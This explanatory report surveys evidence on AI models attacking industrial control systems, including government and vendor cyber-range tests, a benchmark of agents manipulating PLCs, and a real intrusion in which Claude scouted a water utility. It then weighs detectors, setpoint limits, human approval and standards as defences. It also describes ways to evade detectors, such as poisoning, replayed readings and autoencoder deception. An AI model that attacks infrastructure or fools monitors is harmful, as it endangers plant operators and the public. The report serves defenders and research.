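The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the attack. AISI pointed out that this showed little about the model's ability to attack OT, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range.

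AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It also solved a 32-step attack on a simulated office network in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also gave the model its initial access, and nobody defended either network.

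AISI has no security product to sell, and its figures on the pace of change are among the more careful ones available. It estimates how long a hacking task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, before models fail more than one time in five. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then did better than either trend predicted. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

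2^(t/d)

Over a year, that is a factor of 2.8 with the older estimate and 5.9 with the newer one. The tasks are narrow and not specifically industrial, and only six of them take an expert eight hours or more.

The office network had stopped the early version of Mythos Preview, so results on better-protected networks matter. AISI built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

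Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so this result concerns only the first part of an attack on a plant. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The computers ran automated protection, but no security staff were watching.

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, from Help Net Security, describes tests by the management and technology consultancy Booz Allen on a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The testers told the AI models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. In one run, a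 model started acting in the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking in at the perimeter.

The test was not fully autonomous, because the models needed a person's approval before anything physical happened. The article also doesn't give the number of runs each objective took, so a model that succeeded once in twenty attempts would have "cleared" it just as one that succeeded every time would. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the same laboratory alongside its defence services. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covers a separate test of 18 models, in which the company found that its own countermeasures cut the success of AI attackers by more than 95 per cent.

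### Turning access into a physical effect

A command may not cause harm even if the controller accepts it. If an intruder changes the speed of the pump on the example tank, the PLC may change it back on its next cycle, a few milliseconds later. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that could reach a controller were able to cause a harmful condition that lasts.

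The team, from universities in China and Britain, connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a vessel whose level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some live readings. It had to work out for itself how to communicate with the controller and which of the controller's values mattered. On the single tank, the goal was to keep the level above 85 per cent, or 2.55 metres on the example tank, for 30 seconds.

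Five language models attempted each of the 16 combinations three times, with up to an hour and 100 actions per attempt. The team judged the 240 attempts from network and process records and ignored what the agents claimed to have achieved.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed any value in it | 141 |
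| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

Agents failed mainly at two points. In 98 runs they never managed to read valid data, and in 62 they changed a relevant value but could not hold the harmful condition. The overall success rate is the product of three shares:

142/240 × 137/142 × 75/137 ≈ 0.59 × 0.96 × 0.55 ≈ 0.31

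The middle share is close to 1, so an agent that could read data from these controllers could nearly always change the process too. The team had deliberately left the controllers writable, so agents should succeed less often at a plant that restricts writes.

The first difficulty depended heavily on the make of controller. Agents read data from the Siemens PLC in all 60 runs and from the Schneider PLC in 58, but from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs in only 12 each. When the team replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and achieved the harmful goal in 30. An unusual protocol therefore delays an agent, but Zhou and colleagues warn against treating it as lasting protection.

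The second difficulty came from the process itself. Once agents had changed a relevant value, they reached the goal in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank but in only 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks, where they had to overfill one tank and keep another about half full. The single tank was easy partly because its program forced the level down only at 90 per cent, so an agent could hold it at 87 per cent.

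The strongest model, GPT 5.5, had much less trouble with the physics. It succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models together. Understanding how a process behaves was still a barrier for most of the models but hardly for GPT 5.5, at least on processes this simple. GPT 5.5 is also older than the models that solved Zero Energy. But it was not fully reliable, succeeding in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 combinations.

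Better information about the process also helped the agents. When the team added readings from inside the process and the control loops in 90 matched runs, the share of runs that reached the goal after changing a relevant value rose from 44.2 to 64.0 per cent. This supports CSET's advice to protect process data, although CSET had stored readings in mind and these agents learned from live ones.

The experiment leaves out much of what protects a real plant. The agents started with a connection to the controller, and Zhou and colleagues did not test how operators would respond or whether an independent safety system would have intervened. The agents also had instructions to make small changes and check the effect of each. An experienced engineer would work that way anyway, but a novice directing an agent might not think to ask for it.

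### Where a model still needed an expert

Attackers can often do harm with commands that the controller is built to accept. Exploiting a flaw in the controller's software to run their own code on it is harder, but can give them deeper control. The security company Forescout tested how far AI could help with this. Its researchers had written an exploit, a program that uses such a flaw, for one model of PLC, and they asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model.

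Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of help. It followed false leads, and several sessions ran out of memory for the conversation before it found the cause of the problem. A researcher had to point it to the right part of the software and switch to a version with more memory. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74. Once past the main obstacle, Claude produced two working variants within 12 minutes. When the researchers then tried to extend the exploit, Claude's code permanently destroyed the controller.

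Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without damaging the controller. This result best fits CSET's forecast, because the person who got useful work from the model was an expert who could tell when it was wrong. However, the test covered only one exploit on one device, and Forescout used models older than Mythos Preview. The company expects such work to need less and less expertise, as has happened with ordinary software. That seems likely, but one test can't show a trend, and the same post promotes Forescout's own approach to automated defence.

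Frenos, another security company, tested only planning. Its researchers gave ten models information about a target and asked them to put together the steps of an attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent.

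Sabin presents both results as success rates for complete plans, but for different groups of models. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives the range for the best three as 89.5 to 92.9 per cent and describes them as leading commercial models. Neither article explains why supposedly frontier models did so much worse. They may have refused more often, which would presumably count as failure, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos did not name the models. The strongest US open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time, and the strongest foreign one 36.2 per cent.

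The headline figure of 90 per cent therefore applies to plans from three of the ten models. Of the 16,980 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan, 13,884 were single decisions and 576 were simulated runs. According to Yeni Şafak, the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. For the example tank, a plan might start with logging in to the engineering workstation without explaining how the attacker gets the password. Frenos says its tests do not show that AI can choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

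### What intruders have done with AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder who apparently knew nothing about OT used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organisations. The firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to examine the part concerning Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly attack programs written by AI.

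The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server linking the office to the plant's systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. Dragos found no sign that the intruder had been looking for industrial equipment or had any meaningful knowledge of it. The server's login page required a single password. Claude studied the supplier's documents, compiled likely passwords and tried them in bulk, but none worked. Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems.

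Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the network. Dragos estimates that AI also cut the time needed to write the attack programs from days or weeks to hours. This estimate is based on experience, because nobody timed a human doing the same work in the same network. The incident is still the best real-world evidence against the second half of CSET's forecast. Although AI did not get the attacker into the target, it pointed someone without OT skills to a target they would probably have missed.

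Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, and data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, support that finding. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in its misuse report fitted existing categories in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. According to Anthropic, the catalogue has no entry for an AI that directs a whole attack and changes its approach without a human. So defenders mostly face familiar actions that follow one another faster.

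*What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), by Help Net Security, presents know-how as the remaining barrier, but also reports evidence from the security company Kaspersky that this barrier could weaken. Several groups, including one that targets Russian defence companies, now use malware partly written by AI. Kaspersky also believes that industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge collecting there. How likely this is depends on whether the suppliers train on those conversations, which varies by product and contract.

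Intruders have also caused physical damage in attacks that nobody has publicly attributed to AI. According to Help Net Security, over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in Britain for four days. CISA and other US agencies have also been tracking a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has attacked PLCs in government facilities, waterworks and the energy sector since at least March 2026. Help Net Security notes that the group's method needs no exploit.

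Rare skill was therefore a weaker protection than many owners assumed, even before AI. Anyone who can reach an unprotected controller can stop a pump, but keeping a tank slightly too full for a week without anyone noticing takes knowledge of the process. AI could make a larger difference to that second kind of attack. Human groups are also acquiring this knowledge by mapping control loops. Dragos tracks 26 industrial threat groups, according to SecureWorld.

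### Which controls slowed the AI

The two cases differed most clearly in their passwords. In Monterrey, one password that was not on Claude's list kept the intruder out. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models got in largely by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Claude had also tried default passwords in Monterrey, so the difference was probably that somebody at the utility had changed them. Requiring a second proof of identity would have been much safer than relying on a password that happened not to be guessed.

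Separated networks slowed the models in the Booz Allen test but did not stop them. Firewalls and protection software blocked some actions and flagged others, but the models often switched methods or found another route. In IEC 62443 terms, the plant was divided into zones, but one conduit led into all of them. A single supervisory gateway had open, already authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Any good network diagram would have shown this weakness.

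Settings on the equipment also blocked some commands. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. These protections are old and simple, similar to the key switch on a PLC, which an agent with only network access cannot turn. Two examples don't show how reliable such protections are.

The tests provide almost no evidence about monitoring, which Lee and Conway treat as essential in their five critical controls. Neither AISI's ranges nor Zhou and colleagues' tests included a security team, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses that Zero Energy does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. This is a serious gap for judging how a well-defended plant would fare. It matters less for many real plants, because so few monitor their OT networks properly.

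The evidence most weakens the assumption that obscurity protects a plant. Models recognised industrial equipment without documents, learned unfamiliar protocols by trial and error, and identified which values mattered by changing them and monitoring the process. The assumption that a flaw can wait because it is difficult to exploit is also in doubt. In earlier research, Forescout told most owners that such advanced attacks should not be a top priority. It now advises them to reconsider, though its test suggests that exploiting these flaws is still difficult.

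Much of this evidence supports the established-controls view, because the AI mostly exploited weaknesses that those controls already cover. The NCSC takes a similar position. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the tools and standards to protect against AI-powered attacks already exist, and that only the urgency is new.

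Responding quickly is particularly hard for plants, however. The NCSC's general advice to organisations includes dealing with vulnerabilities within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. A plant that plans its outages weeks ahead cannot patch a controller that quickly, and if the old system runs the pumps, taking it offline stops production. Such a plant has to rely more on restricting who can reach the controller and what they can write to it.

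### What AI can and cannot speed up

The time an attacker needs has two parts:

total time = time to reach and understand the controller + time for the process to respond

AI has shortened the first part of the attack. If an intruder crossed the example plant's network in 16 minutes, as the model did in Booz Allen's laboratory, and understood the tank at once, they could start raising the level immediately. The pump would still take almost 12 minutes to raise it to 2.7 metres, whether a person or an AI gave the command. The whole attack would take about 28 minutes, compared with perhaps a week in the past.

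The days that the faster attacker no longer needs were the owner's best chance to notice an intruder in the office network and disconnect the plant. Against the slower attacker, a perimeter alarm would still have helped even if someone read it the next morning. Against the faster one, the plant needs either a response within half an hour, day or night, or an automatic limit. Slow processes give the owner more time. A large reservoir may take hours to overflow, while a turbine can leave its safe range in seconds.

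An attacker's lack of skill can also be dangerous. An expert who wants to stay hidden takes care not to break anything, but someone who sends an agent into a plant they don't understand can't ensure that it does the same. Sabin points out that even an unsuccessful attempt can disrupt industrial systems, which may react badly to unexpected traffic. Forescout's researchers knew their device well, yet it still ended up unusable. If the same thing happened at the example plant, the owner would have to find a replacement PLC before reloading the approved program.

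## Whether to harden the model or limit what it can do

An attacker may cross a plant network in minutes, so the owner has to decide beforehand what happens when somebody deceives a model. They can harden the model with training and checks that make it more difficult to deceive, or limit what its output can do to the plant. The evidence so far favours spending on limits first wherever a model can send commands. A temperature limit works the same way against every attacker, while few hardened models have faced an attacker who knew how the defence worked. But limits allow slow harm to continue until somebody notices it.

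### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion. Pasikhani and colleagues added simulated attacks to their detectors' training data, using the programs they had trained to delay sensor messages. The attacking programs look for delays that the current detector misses, the detector trains on those delays, and the attackers then search again. In simplified form, the two sides play this game:

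the detector minimises, and the attacker maximises, (gain from the attack − success of detection)

After 100 passes of such training, the five detectors' F1 scores had risen by 9.4 to 13.6 per cent against the more aggressive attack, by an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Before this training, an attacker with full knowledge and a stealthier strategy had cut recall to 0.001 or less, and a gain of about a tenth would not make such a detector useful again.

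The team also trained detectors against an attacker that kept adapting, which is a fairer test. The best balance between missed attacks and false alarms came from combining several types of detector, adversarial training and an extra detector that learned by trial and error. However, the same team designed both the attack and the defence, so the result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker with a different method.

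The training also takes effort. The attacking programs needed about 450 practice runs before their strategy settled, and a plant would have to repeat much of this whenever its process changed. *DODEM* (2023), a defence for industrial sensor networks, is meant to save some of this effort. A separate detector looks for signs of an attack, and its result determines whether the model gets adversarial or ordinary retraining. But an attacker who deceives the detector probably also prevents the adversarial retraining.

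### Checks inside and beside the model

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces intermediate values. An altered input may look normal but still produce unusual intermediate values. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), a general survey, describes several studies that trained a second network to recognise altered inputs from these values. Similar checks can look for backdoors. There is little industrial evidence, since Walita and colleagues discussed such checks for their backdoored water detector but did not test them.

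An auxiliary model examines the input itself. The survey's example is MagNet, an autoencoder that is trained on ordinary data and rejects any input it cannot reconstruct well. The learned detector on the example tank works the same way. Adding an autoencoder to protect a soft sensor therefore gives the intruder a second model to deceive, and Erba and colleagues have already deceived models of this type.

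Developers of such detectors often argue that this extra work will deter attackers. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023), which presents a detector for industrial sensor data, considers an attacker who has access to the detection method. It argues that the attacker would first have to learn the normal patterns and then design an attack that follows them, which would "certainly increase its work factor", but it does not measure the increase. In the study by Erba and colleagues, an attacker who had already trained an autoencoder on normal data needed about 5 milliseconds to disguise each set of readings.

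### How detectors perform on a real plant

Much of the evidence for learned detectors comes from simulators and test rigs. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on Argonne National Laboratory's real liquid sodium test loop, which has 143 data channels. He took recordings of normal operation and added disturbances that imitate attacks, such as slow sensor drift or small setpoint changes that an operator might make.

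Blakely fixed the number of false alarms before looking at any results. The detectors worked on one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A detector that decides on every sample and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the normal ones gives operators about three false alarms a day. At 1 per cent, they get about 29.

The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged at the stricter setting. The classical detectors use older statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, which learns how sensors normally move together. The disturbances mostly go well beyond normal operation but stay within each channel's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not sound.

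| Disturbance | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Small setpoint changes, as if by an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
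| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A plant owner who chose a neural detector for its simulator results would find that it performs much worse in the plant. Blakely cites an earlier comparison of thirty methods, by Hartung and others, that also found much lower scores on two pilot plants than those usually published for the simulator. The older methods did far better here, and they need less computation. One method that learns causal links between channels could not finish training on just 20 channels within half an hour.

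The perfect scores need the same caution as the poor ones. Blakely's disturbances imitate an attacker who knows the process, but nobody adjusted them to evade a particular detector. The two-tank autoencoder described earlier, essentially a small case of principal component analysis, stores only the average of two levels. An intruder could evade it by changing a single reading. The test period also fell within the training period, which may have affected flexible neural networks differently from simpler methods.

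Combining detectors helps only if they measure different things. One of Blakely's detectors, which measures how fast readings change, did no better than guessing when a disturbance shifted readings by a constant amount. It did worse than guessing when a sensor froze, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. Principal component analysis separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. The owner could run both, but two detectors each set to three false alarms a day may together produce six.

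### Checks against physics

Physical-consistency checks compare readings with relations such as the tank equation, and they meet attacks that falsify some readings and leave others alone. Kim and colleagues describe neural networks with physics built into their training, which minimise

loss = error on the data + violation of the physical equations

For the tank, the second term would grow whenever the predicted level rose faster than the flows allow. This helps most where a plant has little data, because the equations rule out many wrong predictions.

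Relations that a detector learns from data are less dependable. In Blakely's comparison, the detectors that look for broken relations between channels flagged at least 84 per cent of disturbed samples for five of the seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real plant, they reached that rate only for growing noise and flagged 2 per cent or less for the other disturbances. A written equation might do better, but his comparison did not include one.

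In tests, attackers who took these checks into account did well. Jia and colleagues got falsified records past fixed rules without knowing the rules. Kim and colleagues describe an attack by Gunawardena and others that deceives a detector while preserving the dependencies between sensors. The checks still raise the number of sensors an intruder must control, and simple ones require almost no resources. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest setting limits in the PLC on how fast a value may change and how late the process may respond to a command. An engineer can read and understand these limits.

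### Where the data came from, and who may query the model

One defence against poisoning is data provenance, which means recording which sensor produced each training reading, when, and who has handled it since. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to know where their training data are stored, keep them under the organisation's control and manage who can view or change them.

Good records would expose someone who rewrote rows of the training set, as in the backdoor by Walita and colleagues, but not a false reading from a compromised sensor, because the record would correctly name that sensor as the source. In that case, the records mainly help afterwards, when engineers can use them to find every model trained on the sensor's data. To reduce the damage beforehand, a buyer can ask how a detector performs after training on bad data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control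 Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors in this way, using data from the SWaT water plant. The strongest test of prevention is still the one by Kravchik and colleagues, in which an attacker who knew everything about the detector often failed when its threshold was low.

Defences can also interfere with each other. In federated learning, sites may add noise to their updates to prevent others from reconstructing their private data. According to two studies in Kim and colleagues' survey, this noise can make poisoned updates harder to detect.

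Query limits delay an attacker who wants to copy a model, and the length of the delay depends on how complicated the model is. An intruder who needs ten queries to locate the two-tank detector's threshold would need two days if the supplier allowed five a day. But a plant that sends the service one reading a second makes 86,400 queries a day, so no supplier could set the limit that low. Kim and colleagues also describe a method by Sanyal and others that needs fewer queries, and side-channel attacks do not rely on queries.

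An attacker may instead learn a model of the plant by listening to its network traffic. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes feeding the attacker slightly misleading data so that the learned model is wrong. The method is meant for decoy systems that imitate a plant. In a working plant, the altered signals could disturb the process.

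### A temperature setpoint with two limits

Suppose the example plant adds a heater, and an AI system chooses its setpoint. The setpoint must stay between 60 and 80 °C and may move by at most 0.5 °C a minute. A short program outside the AI system enforces both rules. Every minute it calculates

target = the model's request, cut to between 60 and 80

new setpoint = old setpoint + (target − old setpoint), with the change cut to at most 0.5 in either direction

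An attacker manipulates the model into outputting a target of 95 when the setpoint is 70. Whatever method the attacker used, the program caps the target at 80 and raises the setpoint by only 0.5 per minute, so the setpoint takes (80 − 70) / 0.5 = 20 minutes to reach 80. The operators have that time to notice the change, and if they don't, the heater ends up at a temperature its engineers have approved.

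Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats, recommends checks of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption*, he wants plants to compare an AI system's setpoints with equipment specifications, as control systems already do with operators' entries. He would add four checks between the AI system and the controller:

- Reject any value outside the equipment's limits.
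- Cap how fast a value can change.
- Flag anything outside the normal operating range.
- Require a person to sign off changes that affect safety.

Rejecting a value is stricter than reducing it to the limit. If the program refused the request for 95, the setpoint would stay at 70 and the refusal would serve as a warning. But an attacker who knows the rules would request 80, which the program would accept.

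An attack is harder to catch if it makes the model request 79 °C for months, because that temperature stays within both limits. Hoffman's third check would flag it if the heater normally runs between 68 and 74 °C, but not if some products need 79 °C. If the life of the heater's seal halves with every 10 °C increase, a seal that lasts 24 months at 70 °C would last about 13 months at 79 °C, and its early failure would look like ordinary wear.

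The model could also keep moving the setpoint between 60 and 80 °C. At 0.5 °C a minute, each cycle would take 80 minutes, so the equipment would go through 18 a day, and repeated heating and cooling can weaken metal. Engineers could limit the number of reversals or the time spent at high temperature. For instance, an allowance of 100 degree-hours a month above 75 °C would run out after 25 hours at 79 °C. But engineers can write such rules only for harms they have already thought of.

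A setpoint check also relies on an accurate temperature sensor. If an intruder makes the sensor read 10 degrees low, a PLC that holds the reading at 80 will heat the liquid to 90, even though every setpoint is valid. Only a separate safety system with its own sensor would cut the power, and the owner needs one with or without AI.

### What the joint guidance asks for

CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. It advises owners to consider, before adopting AI, whether an established tool would do the job. For plants that adopt AI, it recommends both testing models against attacks and limiting what they can do, but most of its engineering advice is about limits.

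CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set safe operating bounds for their devices, with thresholds at which the plant reverts from the AI system to conventional automation or manual control. Where an AI system updates control logic, they want points at which a person must intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor. They also advise engineers to add the AI system's possible failures, and the steps for bypassing it, to the plant's existing safety procedures.

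The guidance suggests that as a plant's practice matures, its software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection", which fits poorly with Blakely's results. Adding a detector to a fixed limit is sensible, but dropping the limit would replace a rule that an engineer can check with a detector that might perform far worse on the plant than it did on a simulator.

The guidance recommends one-way data transfers out of the OT network, through intermediate storage that staff can audit. Its sample business case is a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, intended to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. Such a model doesn't need a route back to the controllers, so one-way transfers would hardly limit the project.

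A one-way link complicates updates, because if a new version of the model cannot come in over the network, somebody has to carry it in. In Hoffman's survey, 24 per cent of respondents named compromised removable media, such as USB drives and engineers' laptops, as an entry point for attackers, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The owner would need to check the drive or laptop as carefully as she would have checked the connection.

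### Whether human approval works

A person who approves each setpoint can catch a request that breaks no written rule. An experienced operator may know, for example, that 79 °C makes no sense for today's product. But there is little evidence on how often operators in plants catch such requests, because none of the attack experiments on industrial models measured how many bad requests an operator approved.

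Approval is likely to weaken with time. If the AI system makes 40 requests a day and all of them are sound, an operator approves 10,000 in 250 working days. A harmful request the next day would be the first the operator should refuse, after a year of approving every one. Operators could eventually set requests to be accepted automatically, as the engineer in veganmosfet's scenario had done with an assistant.

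CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI reduces oversight and awareness, and that staff may lose the skills they need when the system fails. When an AI system controls equipment directly, they add, problems can escalate before operators notice. One remedy they suggest is keeping people in the loop, because making decisions keeps operators in training. Human approval can maintain operators' skills or let them fade, depending on how much thought each approval requires.

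Approval works better if the operator sees few requests. The plant could let the AI system move the heater freely between 68 and 74 °C and require a signature only outside that range. The operator also needs information that the attacker does not control. If the operator's screen shows the same false reading that the model received, the request will look reasonable. The joint guidance suggests training staff to check AI output by other means, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

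The owner can test this by having a supervisor occasionally insert a wrong but harmless request, with the command blocked, and count how many the operators refuse. If they approve nearly all of them, the signature is a formality and the plant should not rely on it.

### Going back to manual control

Limits and approvals restrict what a deceived model can do, but the plant may at some point have to run without it. For the heater, the first step is easy: staff disconnect the AI system, the PLC holds 70 °C, and the operators keep their screens. If an intruder may have reached the control system itself, the second step is to run the plant by hand.

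Few plants are confident about the second step. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports on another SANS survey, of 696 practitioners. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours, while 34 per cent said they were partially capable and 40 per cent did not know. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) says the 15 per cent figure is cited in a report of 17 November 2026 by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which urges US policymakers to strengthen the security of such systems.

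The figure does not measure how many plants could run without AI. A plant in the other 85 per cent may be able to switch off its setpoint model and run on its PLCs. The figure matters for attacks in which a plant also loses its conventional controls, and for plants that have not kept their conventional programs up to date since the AI system took over.

Forty-eight hours is also a modest target. Hoffman notes that in the 2025 SANS survey, almost 20 per cent of incidents took more than a month to remedy. The longest shutdown in the 2026 survey lasted a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

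Having a plan for reduced or manual operation is clearly easier than running a plant on it for days. In an earlier survey by the SANS Institute, 56 per cent of organisations said they had a documented and rehearsed plan of this kind. The question differed from the one in 2026, so the two figures do not show a decline. Managers are more optimistic than the people who would do the work. Every security chief in the 2026 survey expected the plant to keep running through a complete compromise of its office systems, and 38 per cent expected it to do so indefinitely. Help Net Security notes that the group of security chiefs was smaller than the main sample. They said plant managers and front-line staff have to take part in only 58 per cent of their exercises.

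Reliance on what a few veteran employees know is another weak point. In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two of these employees would delay their response or create severe risk. Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026) quotes Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, on plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer employed the engineer who knew why it was configured that way. Nobody could confirm that the backup was still correct. Somasundaram has a product to sell, but an owner can check for this problem by restoring a backup to a spare controller.

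SANS recommends at least one test a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. The example plant could run for a shift with the AI system off and, on a later day, for a few hours without the central screens. Such tests reduce production, and some plants may be unable to run them safely. John Strand, the owner of a security consultancy, raises a related objection to the coalition's report, calling its advice good but saying that some old systems are hard to replace and cannot even be isolated without serious operational problems.

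### What each approach stops and what it costs

| Harm | Hardening the model | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A deceived model asks for 95 °C | May prevent the request | Hold the setpoint to 80 or refuse the request |
| A deceived model holds 79 °C for months | May reveal it, if 79 is unusual for the plant | Allow it, unless a rule also covers time |
| A false sensor reading makes the PLC overheat the liquid | May flag the reading | A separate safety system cuts the power |
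| A soft sensor misjudges the product | May flag the false input | Do little while every value stays in range |
| Someone copies the model | Query limits slow the copying | No effect |
| An intruder rewrites the PLC's program | No effect on the rewriting, though a detector may notice the result | Physical limits hold, but limits inside that program may not |

Hardening doesn't restrict what the AI system can do, so the plant keeps most of the benefit. But it causes false alarms and requires computing time and skilled staff. Respondents to Hoffman's survey named a lack of AI skills or resources among the biggest obstacles to using AI for their own defence.

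Limits reduce the benefit that justified the AI system. Suppose each degree closer to the best setpoint saves 10 dollars an hour, and a change in the raw material raises the best setpoint from 70 to 76 °C for four hours. An instant change would save 240 dollars. With the cap of 0.5 °C a minute, the setpoint takes 12 minutes to catch up, which costs 6 dollars. If an operator also takes an hour to approve the change, the plant loses another 60 dollars, bringing the total loss to more than a quarter of the benefit. With these figures, waiting for approval costs ten times as much as the cap, which is another reason to require approval only for unusual requests. A limit of 74 °C would cost money every time the best setpoint was higher, so engineers should set the range by what the equipment can withstand, not by habit.

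The two approaches affect different parts of the same loss:

largest loss = worst loss per hour that the limits allow × hours until somebody notices

If running the heater at 79 °C causes 2 dollars of extra wear an hour, the wear costs 336 dollars over a week and about 8,800 dollars over six months. Tighter limits reduce the hourly cost, and better detection reduces the number of hours. A hardened model is one way to detect the problem sooner, but it is unclear how much it would help against an attacker who knows about it, and every detector in Blakely's comparison missed the replayed readings. A technician who inspects the seal once a month would keep the loss below about 1,500 dollars without any machine learning.

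## Whether existing standards and laws cover the model

An owner who wants a hardened model, or firm limits around one, needs suppliers to deliver it and auditors to check it, and both usually work from written standards. The main industrial security standard covers in detail who may access a model, but covers very little about what the model has learned. Newer documents name the attacks on models, and EU law will require protection against them in some plants from December 2027, but none of these texts includes an agreed test.

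### Who does what under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 divides security work among three roles. The asset owner runs the security programme under part 2-1. Integrators and maintenance firms follow part 2-4, and product suppliers follow parts 4-1 and 4-2, which cover secure development and the security functions of each component. Part 3-3 sets requirements for the assembled system. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance (ISAGCA) describes a process in which the owner approves the security requirements for each zone and the supplier advises on what its products can do.

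These roles fit a PLC, which the supplier finishes before the owner switches it on, but they fit the tank's learned detector less well. If the detector retrains every week on the plant's own readings, the owner is still making the product years after buying it, and part 4-1 is written for suppliers. Part 2-1, which is written for owners, doesn't solve this problem. According to Kumar and Vardhan, its 2024 edition grades a security programme on four levels of maturity, from "Initial" to "Improving". These levels measure how well the owner runs the programme, so an owner could presumably score well without addressing training data.

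The standard also defines security levels by the attacker each should withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

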